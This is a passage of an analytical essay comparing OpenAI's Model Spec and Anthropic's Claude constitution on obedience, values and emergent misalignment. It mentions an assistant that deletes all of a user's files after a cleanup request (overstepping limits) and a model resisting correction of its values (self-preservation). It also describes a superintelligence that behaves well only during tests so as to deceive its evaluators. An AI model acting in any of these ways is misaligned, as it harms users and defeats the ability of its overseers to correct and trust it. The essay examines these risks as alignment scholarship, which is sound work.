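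OpenAI's main reason is that it doesn't want to settle moral questions for everyone. A model that obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society would be applying OpenAI's view of what is good. OpenAI also expects that a clear public target will still be necessary when models are much more intelligent. On ethics and values, it says that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Simon would have agreed, and the remark is close to the idea behind the orthogonality thesis.

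The Model Spec is therefore an attempt at a means-only AI with limits. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists "misaligned goals" as a category of risk and gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to clean up the desktop, whereupon it deletes all the files. Its remedy is for the assistant to follow the chain of command carefully. OpenAI acknowledges that this may fail, because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then do something unwanted in a new situation, as emergent misalignment illustrates.

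Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have values of its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character the company hopes to give Claude, and the company uses the text in training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic previously trained the model on a simple list of principles and now tries to teach it why it should act in certain ways.

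The constitution considers an AI that cares only about conforming to some outside source of instructions. It grants that such an AI might be less likely to undermine human control, since it would have no values of its own that could conflict with its instructions. It rejects this approach partly because an AI that stopped caring about conformity would have no other ethical concern to restrain it, and partly because training a model to be obedient and indifferent might change the rest of its character in unwelcome ways.

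Emergent misalignment makes it more credible that training for obedience could spread to other behavior, since it shows that narrow training can affect how a model acts on unrelated subjects. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers trained their models on bad answers rather than obedience. Helpful-only models would be a better test. If they were less honest than ordinary models, for example, even when nobody had asked them to deceive, Anthropic's argument would be much stronger.

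Giving a model its own values brings back the problem of correction, since a model whose values were slightly wrong would have a reason to resist having them fixed. Anthropic responds by ranking safety above the model's other values. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the company's main reason, a worry that its attempts to give Claude good enough values will fail. The constitution therefore still requires a good deal of obedience. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that it makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, and ranks Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude and those businesses above users.

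OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in practice than in their reasons. Both companies' models have a ranked set of principals, and both should refuse some orders. Where no rule applies, OpenAI wants the model to work out what the people instructing it would want, while Anthropic wants it also to care about the outcome. OpenAI concedes that as models act more independently, trust in them will depend more on broad dispositions that the Model Spec's explicit rules cannot fully capture, including reasoning well about human values.

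Keeping models within instructions is hard even for OpenAI, which has made it central to its approach. The company says its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document, can accidentally teach conduct that conflicts with it, and can't cover every situation that comes up in use. OpenAI has written test scenarios meant to cover as much of the document as possible, and believes the results show real improvement, though it says a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules.

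This is evidence about obedience and only weak evidence about arbitrary goals. A model can overstep its instructions while trying to finish the task its user set, as the assistant that deletes the files does, so a failure to follow the Model Spec needn't mean it has a goal that competes with anyone's. But Russell's point was that his coffee robot could be dangerous without a rival goal. The improvement also gives LeCun and Pinker some support, since it suggests that developers can find such faults by testing and reduce them, though the company was measuring its own models.

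### From present models to a superintelligence

Most of the experiments change a model's conduct while holding its abilities roughly constant. The arguments about superintelligence also depend on the reverse, a system whose goal stays the same while its abilities grow enormously. Fine-tuning experiments don't test this, because fine-tuning adds little ability. *Utility Engineering* compares models of different ability, but they were trained separately, so the comparison can't show what would happen to one system's preferences as it improved. Häggström and Totschnig disagree about this case.

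The models tested also cover a narrow range of ability. Domingues and colleagues studied models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily it became misaligned. The two most recent models were the hardest to misalign, but one of them may have been hard to fine-tune for technical reasons. Even a clear trend among eight models would be a poor guide to a machine that outperformed the best humans at nearly everything.

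Another difficulty is that present models all learned from human writing. This may be why they absorb so many human values, as Heylighen says, and why they misbehave in recognisable ways. A system that acquired most of its ability by trial and error on long tasks, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself, might have far fewer human values and misbehave in less familiar ways. Evidence from language models would then lead us to underestimate how likely strange goals are, because those models began with human ones. It could also lead us to underestimate how obedient such a system could be, if emergent misalignment depends on a villain the model learned to imitate from books.

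Finally, tests of conduct are informative only if a system behaves the same way outside them. Present models sometimes behave differently by accident, when a fault appears only in certain contexts. Bostrom's agent that calculates pi would do so deliberately, because behaving well during a test would be the best way to get more digits. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might therefore answer every question in these experiments as one with the right goal would.
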